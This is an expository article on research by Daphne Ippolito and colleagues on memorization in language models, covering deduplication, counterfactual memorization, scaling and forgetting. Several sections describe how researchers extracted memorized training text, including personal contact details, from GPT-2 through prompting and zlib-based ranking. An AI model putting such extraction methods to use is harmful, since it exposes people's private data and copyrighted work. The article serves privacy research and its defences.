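# Daphne Ippolito's research on memorization in neural language models

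## What memorization is, and the state of the research in 2020

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words and can write text by picking likely words one after another. Developers train these models on very large collections of documents, mostly from the web. Memorization means that a model retains particular passages from those documents, as opposed to general patterns of language or widely repeated facts.

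Daphne Ippolito, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, has studied memorization since 2021, mostly in a group with Nicholas Carlini, Katherine Lee, Matthew Jagielski, Florian Tramèr and Chiyuan Zhang. The group's work builds on a December 2020 result, in which a team that included four of these researchers, but not Ippolito, recovered hundreds of training passages from OpenAI's model GPT-2.

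### From training text to generated text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Ippolito (2021), in *Understanding the Limitations of Using Large Language Models for Text Generation*, a doctoral dissertation, gives the example of "hippopotamus", which a typical vocabulary splits into "hip", "pop", "ota" and "mus", while the commoner "homework" stays whole. The model itself is a neural network, a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole passage:

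P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the parameters to make this product as large as possible for the training documents. In practice, developers minimize its negative logarithm, called the loss, which falls whenever the model puts more probability on the token that came next. The loss is calculated the same way whether that token follows from grammar or is the next digit of somebody's phone number. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the best possible solution to the training task is to memorize which token follows every opening in the training set.

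To generate text, a user supplies a prompt. The program runs the network on it, selects a next token, adds that token to the prompt and repeats. Greedy decoding always selects the most likely token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. The program can instead draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. After "The dog ate my", greedy decoding would give "homework", while random drawing would occasionally give "brains".

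Greedy decoding allows a simple test of memorization. A researcher splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a continuation, then prompts the model with the prefix. Ippolito gives the example of a training set that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model is given "My phone number is" and produces exactly "555-6789", the string is extractable.

A model can complete a prompt correctly without having stored a particular passage. Given "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA", GPT-2 produces 94107, a correct zip code for the city. Carlini and colleagues accepted that this, like spelling words correctly, is memorization in some abstract sense, but they wanted a definition that singled out unintended memorization. They called a string "k-eidetic memorized" if some prompt makes the model output it and it occurs in at most k training documents. The definition includes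 the MIT software licence, which GPT-2 reproduces in full and which occurs thousands of times, only if k is large. With k = 1, it covers only strings from a single document, which are much harder to explain as common knowledge.

Lee's slides *Memorization in Language Models* (2022) give a similar range of examples, from "To whom it may concern" to the date of Christmas to a person's social security number. A model might output any of these word for word, with very different consequences. Text and facts are also harder to separate than these examples suggest. *SoK* (2023), a survey of the field, points out that a model that has memorized a sentence stating a fact has also memorized the fact, if only in a low-level form. The output alone therefore rarely shows whether a model has copied a passage or learned something general, and telling the two apart requires knowing what else was in the training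 data and how often.

### Privacy, copyright and testing

The best-known privacy example concerns a man whom the researchers call Peter W. Google's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (2020) shows GPT-2 continuing a prompt that begins "East Stroudsburg Stroudsburg" with his full name, email address, phone number and physical address. In *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) found these details on the open web, though only on six professional pages. They objected that Peter W. had published his details for a particular purpose, and that a customer service chatbot built on the same model might give them to a stranger. Combining details wrongly can do more damage than reproducing them accurately. In another sample, GPT-2 wrote a news story about a real murder and named the victim of an unrelated crime as the killer.

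Personal details are also short, so a test that looks only for long copied passages can miss them. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) therefore counted an email address as extracted whenever it appeared in both the training set and the generated text. The paper tested GPT-2 XL and the newer Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B.

Source code is a good example of the copyright problem because its terms of use are usually explicit. GPT-2 could output 264 lines of the Bitcoin client, the program that runs the currency's network, with six minor mistakes. Carlini and colleagues noticed that the code they recovered almost never included the authorship notice or terms of use, often because these are in a separate file. Someone who pastes such output into a product can't tell from it who wrote the code or on what terms they may use it.

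GPT-3, a model about a hundred times larger than GPT-2, reproduced roughly 240 words of a Harry Potter chapter before its first error. At the time, several organizations were arguing to the US Patent Office that training on copyrighted work is fair use, partly on the assumption that models do not output their training data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote that the copying of any one work would be "at most, de minimis". Wallace and colleagues thought their results weakened this argument but did not settle the question, because there are other arguments for fair use and much may depend on what a product does with the output. They considered a page of Harry Potter in a creative-writing tool a clearer case of infringement than the same page appearing by accident in a translation system.

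Memorization also distorts tests. Developers test a model on text they have kept out of training. If that text was also in the training data, the score means little, because memorization can look like skill. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, found an example in RealNews, a standard collection of news articles. A Reuters report about archaeologists in a cave in Israel appeared in both the training set and the validation set, which is used for testing. The two copies differed only in whether the web address began with "http" or "https". Models trained on the report predicted the tokens in the validation copy about 38 percentage points more accurately than models that had not been trained on it.

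### The extraction of text from GPT-2

Before 2020 many researchers believed that large models memorized very little, because they associated memorization with overfitting, in which a model does much better on its training data than on new text. GPT-2 hardly overfit, since its training loss was only about 10 percent below its test loss. But a model can memorize individual passages even when the average difference is small, and Carlini and colleagues went looking for such passages.

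The researchers chose GPT-2 partly for ethical reasons. The model was public, and its training data was 40 gigabytes of text from public web pages linked on Reddit, so an attack would expose little that was not already public. OpenAI had never released the dataset, so the researchers could not cheat by consulting it. The attack required only the ability to send prompts and see the outputs and their probabilities, not access to the model's parameters.

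The team first generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each. A third started from an empty prompt. For another third, they raised the randomness of the first 20 tokens to vary the openings, and they prompted the rest with snippets of five to ten tokens from web pages.

Then they had to find the memorized text among these samples. Sorting by the probability that GPT-2 assigned to each sample worked badly, because the model also gives high probability to repetitive text, such as "I love you" over and over. So they compared GPT-2's score with a second measure, such as the score from a smaller version of GPT-2 or how well the text compressed with zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive text compresses well, so zlib makes it easy to identify. If GPT-2 gives a passage high probability but zlib can barely compress it, the passage may be memorized, since nothing general about the text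 explains why it is so predictable.

The team combined three ways of generating samples with six ways of ranking them and picked 100 candidates from each of the 18 combinations. Four of the authors searched the web for the 1,800 candidates by hand, and GPT-2's developers then checked them against the actual training data. Of the candidates, 604 were memorized, about a third. The best combination, web snippets ranked with zlib, produced 67 memorized samples out of 100.

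Most of the 604 strings were harmless text, such as news, log files, licences and religious texts. But 46 strings that were not news contained people's names, and 32 strings contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. Some strings came from a single document. One was a random 87-character sequence that appeared ten times on one page and nowhere else in the training set.

A smaller experiment gave the first indication of what affects memorization. One training document listed Reddit links, some of them many times, and the team tried to make three sizes of GPT-2 produce those links. Given the start of a link, the largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced every link that occurred 33 times or more. The medium model produced about half of the links, and the smallest produced none. Model size and repetition both mattered, but a handful of links from one document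 was too little evidence to show how much.

How much GPT-2 had memorized remained unknown. The 604 memorized samples were 0.1 percent of the 600,000 the model generated, and the authors called even that "an extremely loose lower bound" because they had inspected only 1,800. That percentage also describes the model's output, not how much of the training data the model could reproduce.

The prompt also strongly affected how much memorized text the model produced. Greedy decoding gave the first 25 digits of pi correctly when the prompt was "3.14159" and the first 799 when it was "pi is 3.14159". The team had obtained 273 memorized samples by prompting with web snippets. None could be reproduced reliably from the same snippet, but nearly all could when the prompt contained everything that preceded the memorized part. Estimates based on short prompts were therefore certain to be too low, perhaps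 by a wide margin. The team also did not explain why some passages end up with such abnormally low loss.

Researchers had not settled on a remedy either. The obvious candidate was differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one training example barely changes the trained model. It tends to make training slower and models less accurate, particularly on rare material. Applying it to web text also requires deciding what counts as one example, which seems the more basic difficulty. If each web page is one example, the guarantee does little to protect Peter W., whose details were on six pages, and even less to protect a novel with thousands of copies online. Carlini and colleagues also recommended more careful deduplication, the removal of repeated text from training data. OpenAI had already removed duplicate documents, but that does not remove repetition within a document,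 such as the Reddit links that occurred dozens of times on one page.

### Ippolito's earlier work and the three definitions

Carlini, Tramèr, Jagielski and Lee all co-wrote the GPT-2 paper and later wrote with Ippolito. Ippolito appears only in its acknowledgements, among the people who commented on early versions. She was then a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, studying the quality of machine-written text under Chris Callison-Burch and, at Google, Douglas Eck. She, Reno Kriz and others had compared decoding methods meant to make output more varied, and found that none did so without a significant loss of quality.

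In 2020 Ippolito, Daniel Duckworth, Callison-Burch and Eck published a paper on detecting machine-generated text. Developers tend to choose decoding settings that produce text human readers like but with a less varied vocabulary, which leaves statistical traces that automatic classifiers easily detect. The same year Ippolito helped build Real or Fake Text, an online game in which players read a passage sentence by sentence and guess where it changes from human-written to machine-generated. In a later study on the site, players identified the exact sentence 23.4 percent of the time.

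Memorization complicated this line of research. In her dissertation, Ippolito asks whether text should be labeled human-written or machine-generated if a system outputs the first chapter of Harry Potter. Memorization also mattered in practice because she was working on Wordcraft, a writing tool whose users expect suggestions that are not plagiarized. Her first papers on memorization followed in 2021, and she received her doctorate in 2022. Google Research's *Daphne Ippolito*, an older staff profile, lists fall 2023 as the start of her post at Carnegie Mellon. She is now an assistant professor in its Language Technologies Institute and a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to *Daphne Ippolito*, a profile from the research funder Schmidt Sciences.

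Ippolito and her co-authors have used three definitions of memorization. Verbatim memorization means that a model outputs a long string that exactly matches its training data. Approximate memorization means that the output is very close to a training passage but not identical. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) contrasts these two definitions. Counterfactual memorization is how much better a model predicts a document if it was trained on that document than if it was not.

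The same passage can count as memorized under one of these definitions but not another. Changing a single comma can turn a verbatim match into an approximate one. The counterfactual definition differs more from the other two. RealNews contains many notices about stock options that follow one template, with only the company, dates and prices changed. If a model reproduces one of them word for word, that is verbatim memorization. But Zhang and colleagues measured a counterfactual score of only about 0.04, out of a maximum of 1, for such a notice, because models trained without it had been trained on many others almost exactly like it.

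## 2021: duplicated text and counterfactual memorization

The GPT-2 experiment with Reddit links suggested that models memorize repeated text more readily, but it used links from a single document. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) looked at repetition in whole training sets. They measured how much repeated text four standard English datasets contained, removed it, and compared models trained on the original and deduplicated versions of one dataset.

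That dataset was C4, a collection of about 360 million web pages. The others were RealNews, the English part of Wikipedia (Wiki-40B), and LM1B, a set of 30 million single sentences from news commentary. The developers of C4 and RealNews had already tried to remove duplicates, by comparing whole paragraphs in C4 and only the first 100 characters of each article in RealNews. Even so, one 61-word sentence about wedding designs, which includes the words "brilliant ideas would be perfect if it can be applied in real", occurred 61,036 times in C4's training set and 61 times in its validation set.

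### Finding repeated text

Lee and colleagues used a suffix array to find exact repeats in C4 and MinHash to find near-duplicates. Comparing every passage with every other would have taken far too long, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the amount of text.

A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end. In alphabetical order, the suffixes of "banana" are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The suffix array lists their starting positions in that order: (6 4 2 1 5 3). Sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. Here "ana" and "anana" are neighbours because both begin with "ana", which occurs at positions 4 and 2. A program can therefore find every repeated string by going through the list once and comparing each suffix with the next.

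The program joined all the documents in C4 into one long sequence and built a suffix array from it in under 12 hours on a single large machine. It then looked for adjacent suffixes in the array that began with the same 50 or more tokens. Where two documents shared such a string, the program deleted it from one of them and kept the rest of both. Matches of fewer than 10 tokens are common in ordinary English, but the researchers found no accidental matches when they inspected 25-token matches by hand, and they doubled that length to 50 to be safe.

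Exact matching misses pages that differ in small details. C4 contains an advert for flights from Halifax to Basel and another for flights from Maui to Dubrovnik, with the same wording except for the places, the months and the number of flights a week. To catch such pairs, the researchers broke each document into 5-grams, runs of five consecutive words, and compared the two sets using the Jaccard index:

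J = (number of 5-grams in both documents) / (number of 5-grams in either document)

MinHash estimates this index without comparing the documents directly. A hash function assigns each 5-gram a number that is effectively random, and the program keeps only the lowest number for each document. The lowest number across the two documents is equally likely to belong to any of their 5-grams, and the two minimums agree only if both documents contain that 5-gram. The probability of agreement is therefore J. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 hash functions in 450 groups of 20, and two documents became candidates if all 20 minimums agreed in at least one group:

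P(candidate) = 1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

With these settings, a pair with a Jaccard index of 0.8 becomes a candidate more than 99 percent of the time, and a pair with an index of 0.5 about 0.04 percent of the time. The program then calculated each candidate pair's actual index and its edit similarity. To get the edit similarity, it divided the number of edits needed to turn one document into the other by the length of the longer one, then subtracted the result from 1. Pairs that scored above 0.8 on both measures counted as near-duplicates. This method removes whole documents, whereas the suffix array method removes passages.

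Lee and Ippolito contributed equally to the paper. Ippolito ran the near-duplicate removal using code by Andrew Nystrom, extracted the prompts and evaluation sets, and ran evaluations. Carlini wrote the suffix array program, and Lee trained the models.

| Dataset | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens in exact repeats of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% |
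| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.39% | 2.76% |

Much of the near-duplicate text in C4 came from templates like the flight adverts, and the largest group contained 250,933 matching pages. Near-duplicates in RealNews often came from several news sites publishing the same article. LM1B has few exact repeats mainly because 90 percent of its sentences are shorter than 50 tokens.

### The effect of removing it

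The researchers trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each: one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicates and one on C4 without exact repeats. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. A token counted as copied if it was part of a 50-token string that occurred exactly in the training data. After one pass through the training data, copied tokens made up 1.926 percent of the output from the model trained on the original C4, compared with 0.189 percent for the model trained without near-duplicates and 0.138 percent for the one trained without exact repeats. After a second pass the gap was smaller, but the model trained on the original C4 still copied about six to nine times as much as the other two.

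The near-duplicate result is more informative. Removing exact repeats deletes the same kind of string that the test counts, so some reduction in copying was to be expected. Removing near-duplicates used a different criterion and took out only 3 percent of the documents, but it reduced copying almost as much.

The models copied much more when prompted. Given the first 32 tokens of a training document that had duplicates, the original model closely matched the real continuation over 40 percent of the time. The other two models did so less often, but they also copied more when the prompt came from a duplicated document than from a unique one. Lee and colleagues took this as a sign that stricter deduplication might be necessary.

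Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting new text, and in some tests it made them better. It also exposed a problem with existing test scores, because 4.6 percent of C4's validation documents and 14.4 percent of RealNews's had a near-duplicate in the training set. Transformer-XL, an older model trained on LM1B, had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 23.58 on unique validation sentences and 10.11 on sentences with a near-duplicate in the training data.

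The study counted harmless and harmful copying alike, so a phone number, a stock phrase and a quotation from a public figure all added to the same percentage. Most of the copied text that the researchers looked at seemed fairly innocuous. A tenfold fall in copying therefore doesn't show that privacy risk fell tenfold. Deduplication can also delete an author's credit and leave the text, because notices that credit authors often recur across documents. It doesn't remove a password or medical record that appears only once.

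Both techniques are still in use. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, describes removing identical documents first, then near-duplicates with MinHash, then repeated passages with suffix arrays. The MinHash step reduced 12.7 billion documents to 9.8 billion. A single suffix array is impractical for a dataset of that size, so the developers split the data into 56 parts and searched each one separately. If two copies of a passage were assigned to parts at random, they would end up in the same part less than 2 percent of the time.

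In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by counting repeats across the whole dataset. Their method keeps more copies of short or uncommon passages and fewer of long or very common ones. Models trained on the result averaged 52.90 on eight benchmarks, slightly above the 52.79 for suffix arrays applied to the dataset in parts. Keeping exactly one copy of everything gave 52.14, and the original data gave 51.89. The benchmarks measure skill, so they don't show whether the extra copies make a model more likely to reproduce the text.

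There may be duplicates that neither technique can find. According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), as models become more capable, documents that say the same thing in different words have increasingly similar effects on training, so a paraphrase can become as redundant as an exact copy.

### Counterfactual memorization

Lee and colleagues could show that a model had copied a string, but not whether it had needed any particular document to do so. In December 2021 Zhang and colleagues, with Ippolito as second author, addressed this with counterfactual memorization. They adapted the measure from work by Vitaly Feldman on models that classify data. For a training document x:

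mem(x) = (mean accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (mean accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Accuracy here is the proportion of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly, given the actual text up to that point.

To measure this, Zhang and colleagues took the first 2.1 million documents of RealNews, C4 and Wiki-40B, and trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters for each dataset. Each model's training set was a random quarter of the documents, so any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300. The same 400 models could therefore provide a score for every document. Training just one model with x and another without it would not isolate the effect of x, because two runs differ by chance far more than they differ because of one document. Every document would also need its own pair of models.

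Suppose a local news report is in the training data of 100 models, which predict 80 percent of its tokens correctly on average, while the other 300 models predict 30 percent correctly. Then mem(x) = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, and the models' success with the report depends heavily on having trained on it. A page of boilerplate might be predicted with an accuracy of 0.90 by models that trained on it and 0.88 by models that didn't. Its score is only 0.02, although both groups predict it better than the news report.

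In the real data, the highest scores mostly went to unusual text, such as tables, lists, passages in several languages and text in capitals. One RealNews item, an all-capitals announcement from the American Jewish Congress, scored 0.65. Reports of specific events tended to score next highest, and one about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. Templated pages scored low, as did some badly formatted text that even the models trained on it could not predict. A low score can therefore mean either that a document is like many others or that the models failed to learn it.

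The size of the scores depends on how the researchers trained the models. They used 60 epochs, many more than is usual for large models, so that these small ones would fit their data closely. Accuracy on validation text began to fall after about the fifth epoch. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) explain that a model trained without a given text first gets better at predicting it, as it learns the language, and later gets worse, as it memorizes other texts. Counterfactual memorization compares models trained with and without the text at the same stage of training, so the later decline can make the difference look larger.

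Ghosh and colleagues propose comparing a model's prediction of a text with the best prediction that a model trained without it ever reaches. Their measure, contextual memorization, never gives a higher score than counterfactual memorization. By this stricter standard, some of the scores Zhang and colleagues reported may be too high, though the contrast between templates and unusual text would probably remain.

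The same 400 models can also show how one document affects the prediction of another. The counterfactual influence of a training document x on another text x′ is the mean accuracy on x′ of models trained with x, minus that of models trained without x. Memorization is a document's influence on itself. For most validation documents, no single training document made much difference. The exceptions were usually close copies of a training document. An Associated Press story about a book by the former Pope Benedict XVI had an influence of 0.12 on a nearly identical version from another website. For two differently written reports of the same turkey recall, the influence was only 0.04. Influence can therefore identify which training document affected a particular prediction, although in these small models it mainly detected overlapping text.

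### Why repetition has opposite effects

The two papers appear to disagree about repetition. Lee and colleagues found that models copy repeated text more, while Zhang and colleagues found that it has lower counterfactual memorization. Among about 38,000 RealNews documents with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and the counterfactual memorization score was −0.39.

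This happens because, as with the low-scoring stock-option notices, removing one copy leaves the others in place. Each model was trained on a random quarter of the documents. If a document has one near-duplicate, a model trained without the document still has a 25 percent chance of having the near-duplicate in its training data. With five near-duplicates, the chance of having at least one is 76 percent, and with ten it is 94 percent. As copies are added, the score shrinks towards zero, even though every model becomes more likely to reproduce the text.

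In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested both effects on the same models. They used 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these, 1,000 were unique, and the other 500 were 100 originals and four variants of each, with one random token changed in each variant. They trained 1,000 copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, each on a random half of the records. Training on a unique record lowered a model's loss on that record by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for a record with near-duplicates.

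Then they gave the models the questions and compared the generated answers with the real ones using BLEU, which measures overlapping wording from 0 to 1. The average was 0.07 for unique records and 0.36 for those with near-duplicates. By this measure, the records with near-duplicates were about five times as extractable, even though their counterfactual scores were lower. A low counterfactual score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model won't reproduce a text, especially if the text exists in several versions.

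Deduplication has the opposite limitation. It reduces how much a model copies overall, but offers little protection to someone whose details appear in one unusual document. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis on the version of C4 without near-duplicates, most of the documents with the highest counterfactual scores remained, as one would expect, since these documents are rare to begin with.

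### Cheaper ways to measure it

The main practical objection to counterfactual memorization is that measuring it takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues trained 1,200 models, all far smaller than the leading models of 2021. Using fewer models makes the results less reliable. Rankings from two separate sets of models differed a good deal when the sets were small, and agreed closely only when each set had about 100 models or more.

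This makes the method difficult to extend, for example to languages other than English. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, compared English, Spanish, French and Italian medical text using ten models per language. Most scores were close to zero. More than 95 percent of the Spanish scores were below 0.02. The English and Italian scores reached 0.08 to 0.10, and a few French texts exceeded 0.15.

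These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because the models were classifiers that sorted texts by length. The scores measure how well the models learned a label rather than whether they could predict the words. Each language also had its own pretrained model, which could account for some of the differences between languages. Ten models per language is also very few, given how unstable the results from small sets of models were in the earlier study.

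Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, reduced the number of models to two. They split a dataset in half, trained one model on each half, and measured how much more probability the first model gave to each token of its own data than the second did. Patterns found in both halves largely cancel out. With only two models, chance differences between training runs make it hard to judge any single document, as Zhang and colleagues had warned. But the comparison takes little enough computation to use while a model is training. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues added a penalty that applied whenever this gap in probability grew too large. On student essays and patient cases, the penalty brought memorization close to the level of an untrained model with little loss in performance.

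Another method needs only the finished model. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, start from a prompt such as "The murder was committed by". A model may continue with "John Doe" because it memorized a particular document or because that name is a common placeholder. To separate the two, they compare how likely the continuation s is after its own prefix p with how likely it is on average after prefixes drawn at random from the training data:

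ratio = P(s | p) / P(s)

A continuation counts as memorized if it is reasonably likely after its own prefix and the ratio is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". In their tests, "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" had a ratio of 3, while "misguided members of the Autonomie Club" had a ratio of 3,358.

To check the method, Tiwari and colleagues calculated counterfactual memorization for 50 passages from Wikipedia, retraining a small model without each passage in turn. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, which is high enough to rank passages roughly but not to replace one measure with the other. Tiwari's team then applied the ratio to OPT and LLaMA models with up to 13 billion parameters. In the largest models, between 55 and 90 percent of the sequences that would have counted as memorized on probability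 alone failed the new test. Short names, many of them of politicians, celebrities and countries, failed most often.

These percentages depend partly on a loose entry condition. A four-token name qualified for the test if the model gave it a probability of just 1 percent, which is much easier to meet than exact reproduction under greedy decoding. A result that is harder to dismiss comes from 1,000 sequences known to occur only once in the training data. About 40 percent of those that passed the probability test were also common continuations. The GPT-2 researchers had regarded strings from a single document as the clearest cases of memorization, but this result suggests that a single occurrence is weaker evidence than it seemed.

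Some text that counterfactual memorization would filter out still has a high ratio. For example, a shop's refund terms may appear word for word on many websites, and text repeated this widely would score low on the counterfactual measure. But the second half of the terms is very unlikely after a random prefix, so its ratio is high. Text of this kind was among the examples with high ratios.

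## 2022: how much models memorize, and copying that is not exact

The 2021 papers showed what kinds of text models memorize, but not how much of their training data large models can reproduce. The attack on GPT-2 had proved only that the proportion was at least 0.00000015 percent. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) used a more direct test and found that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could reproduce at least 1 percent of its training data. Ippolito was one of the paper's six authors, who listed their names alphabetically.

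Counterfactual memorization can't be measured on a single finished model, so "Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" instead uses a more precise version of extractability that includes the length of the prefix. A string is extractable with k tokens of context if greedy decoding reproduces it exactly from the k tokens that preceded it in the training data. For example, if a model given "My phone number is" produces the phone number that followed those words in training, the number is extractable with four words of context. The person running the test has to know the prefix already, so the result is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user would see.

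### Size, repetition and context

The main experiments used four models from the GPT-Neo family, with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters (GPT-J is the largest). They were trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of web pages, books and code. Testing all of it would have taken over 30 years on one graphics processor, so the researchers tested about 500,000 sequences of up to 500 tokens. They used a suffix array to count repeats and drew equal numbers of sequences from each range of repetition, so that text occurring hundreds of times was as common in the sample as text occurring a few times. The model received each sequence without its last 50 tokens (about 25 words) and had to produce those tokens exactly.

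Larger models memorized more. Each tenfold increase in size added 19 percentage points to the proportion of sequences the model completed. In one comparison, the largest model could complete all but 293 of the 4,812 sequences that the smallest could, and about 10,000 that the smallest could not. One of the 293 was a conference notice in which "United Kingdom" was missing its last letter. The smallest model reproduced the typo, but the two largest corrected it, so their output did not match the original exactly, as the test required.

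Extraction also rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data. In rare cases, the models completed text that occurred only a few times.

Longer prompts also revealed more memorized text. The largest model completed 33 percent of sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65 percent when given 450. For a fixed prompt length, the length of the sequence made almost no difference. A company could reduce extraction by limiting the length of prompts. But the need for long prompts also makes it harder to audit a model without its training data, because the prompts have to come from that data.

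These percentages are much higher than they would be for the Pile as a whole, because Carlini and colleagues deliberately over-represented repeated text in the sample. In a second, random sample, the largest model completed 7 percent of 1,000-token sequences and the smallest 4 percent. GPT-2 XL, whose training data did not include the Pile, completed 2 percent. Carlini and colleagues estimated from these results that at least 1 percent of the Pile is extractable from the 6-billion-parameter model but not from GPT-2 XL.

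Even this is a low estimate, because the test counts only one continuation as correct for each prompt. For sequences with 100 copies, 15.8 percent of outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6 percent matched a passage somewhere in the Pile.

### Memorization or better prediction

Larger models might complete more sequences simply because they are better at predicting text, including text they have never seen. To test this, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2. It completed about 6 percent of the sequences in the main sample, compared with 40 percent for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger versions of GPT-2 did little better than smaller ones. The sequences GPT-2 completed were mostly runs of numbers, repeated tokens and common phrases.

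This is good evidence that most of the 40 percent depended on training on the Pile. It is weaker evidence that the model had memorized each passage, since the model could also have learned common templates from the Pile's code and boilerplate. GPT-2 was trained on different data, so comparing the two models doesn't separate these possibilities.

The later work by Tiwari and colleagues, which filters out common continuations, suggests that the distinction matters more as models grow. In the OPT and LLaMA models, the number of sequences that passed their stricter test rose with model size, but their share of all extractable sequences generally fell. So larger models do memorize more, but some of the 19-point increase may come from better prediction.

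### Other models

Carlini and colleagues repeated the tests on three other groups of models, and only the effect of size held up cleanly.

T5, a Google model family, learns by filling gaps in text, so the researchers counted a sequence as memorized if the model restored every missing token. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters did this for 3.5 percent of sequences that occurred 100 times. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 53.6 percent, although on a different task. Memorization did not always increase with repetition. T5 memorized a larger share of sequences with 138 to 158 copies than of those with 159 to 196, apparently because the first group consisted mainly of blank space.

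The second group was the three models from the deduplication study. For text with fewer than 35 copies in the original dataset, removing exact repeats cut memorization from 3.6 to 1.2 percent. The benefit disappeared above about 100 copies, and text with at least 408 copies was still much more extractable than the rest. This is probably because, among so many copies of a passage, some differed slightly and were not removed.

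Meta trained the third group, the OPT models, on a deduplicated dataset that overlapped with the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorized a smaller fraction of the Pile than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model. Either careful data preparation or modest differences in what the dataset contained could explain this, and the researchers could not tell which without access to the dataset.

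In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) found the same pattern in 20 newer models from six families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Within a family, memorization rose roughly with the logarithm of size, but rates differed between families by up to a factor of 100. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, completed nearly 10 percent of sequences. OLMo 3 completed a smaller proportion than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, which the researchers attribute to OLMo 3's larger training set.

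The effect of context has also held up. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) found that lengthening the prefix from 32 to 128 tokens made the true continuation more likely in all three instruction-tuned models they tested, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the continuation's probability because greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no, which can depend on a single token. If the right token has a probability of 49 percent and a wrong one 51 percent, the whole continuation counts as a failure.

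They also put another document in front of the prefix, as chatbots do when they look something up. This reduced extraction overall, mainly in borderline cases, but it made some sequences extractable that had not been before.

### Examples seen early in training

All of these tests used finished models. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, including Ippolito as one of eleven authors, investigated whether a model forgets an example as training continues in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022).

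The researchers trained two models on the same data, except that one also received a set of planted examples at a chosen point. They then continued training both models on ordinary data alone. At intervals, they ran a privacy attack to test whether they could still tell which model had received the planted examples. They counted an example as forgotten after k steps if the attack's success rate had dropped to a set level, such as the 50 percent expected from guessing.

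For speech and language models, the planted examples were random strings. The attack ranked each planted string against all the other strings that the researchers could have chosen, according to how well the model predicted them:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses needed to find the string.

In a speech recognition model, exposure for strings planted 20 times fell from 14.0 to 5.6 over the next 10,000 training steps, which made them about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, exposure was about 2, slightly above the level for strings the model had never seen. The decline was slower in an image classifier. Ten epochs after the classifier was trained on the planted images, about 65 percent of the images that the attack identified as planted had in fact been planted.

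The language model is the weakest of the three cases because it memorized little to begin with. It had only 110 million parameters, and exposure reached just 2 before returning to the chance level of 1 within 10,000 steps.

Repetition slowed forgetting. Images planted ten times were easier to detect after 20,000 steps than images planted once were after 200. Unusual images were also forgotten more slowly than typical ones.

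Jagielski and colleagues think that randomness in training explains the fading. A planted example shifts the model's parameters slightly, and later batches shift them again in ways an attacker can't predict, which hides the first shift. To check this, they gave the attacker the full training data and the exact batch order, so the attacker could rerun the training with and without the example and compare the results. On a small image classifier, this attack was still 97 percent accurate long after the example had appeared.

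They also proved a version of the claim for a much simpler task, estimating the average of normally distributed data one random example at a time. Suppose two runs differ only in their first example, which is v in one and −v in the other. After k further steps, the difference between the distributions of possible results is at most:

(2α / k) × vᵀΣ⁻¹v

Here Σ describes the spread of the ordinary data, and α is a fixed parameter of Rényi divergence, the measure of difference. The limit halves when k doubles, and it is higher for an unusual v. This matches the experiments, though the proof does not cover neural networks.

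Memorization isn't guaranteed to fade in every kind of model. For k-means, a method for sorting data into groups, the researchers constructed a case in which one outlier determines the grouping no matter how much data follows.

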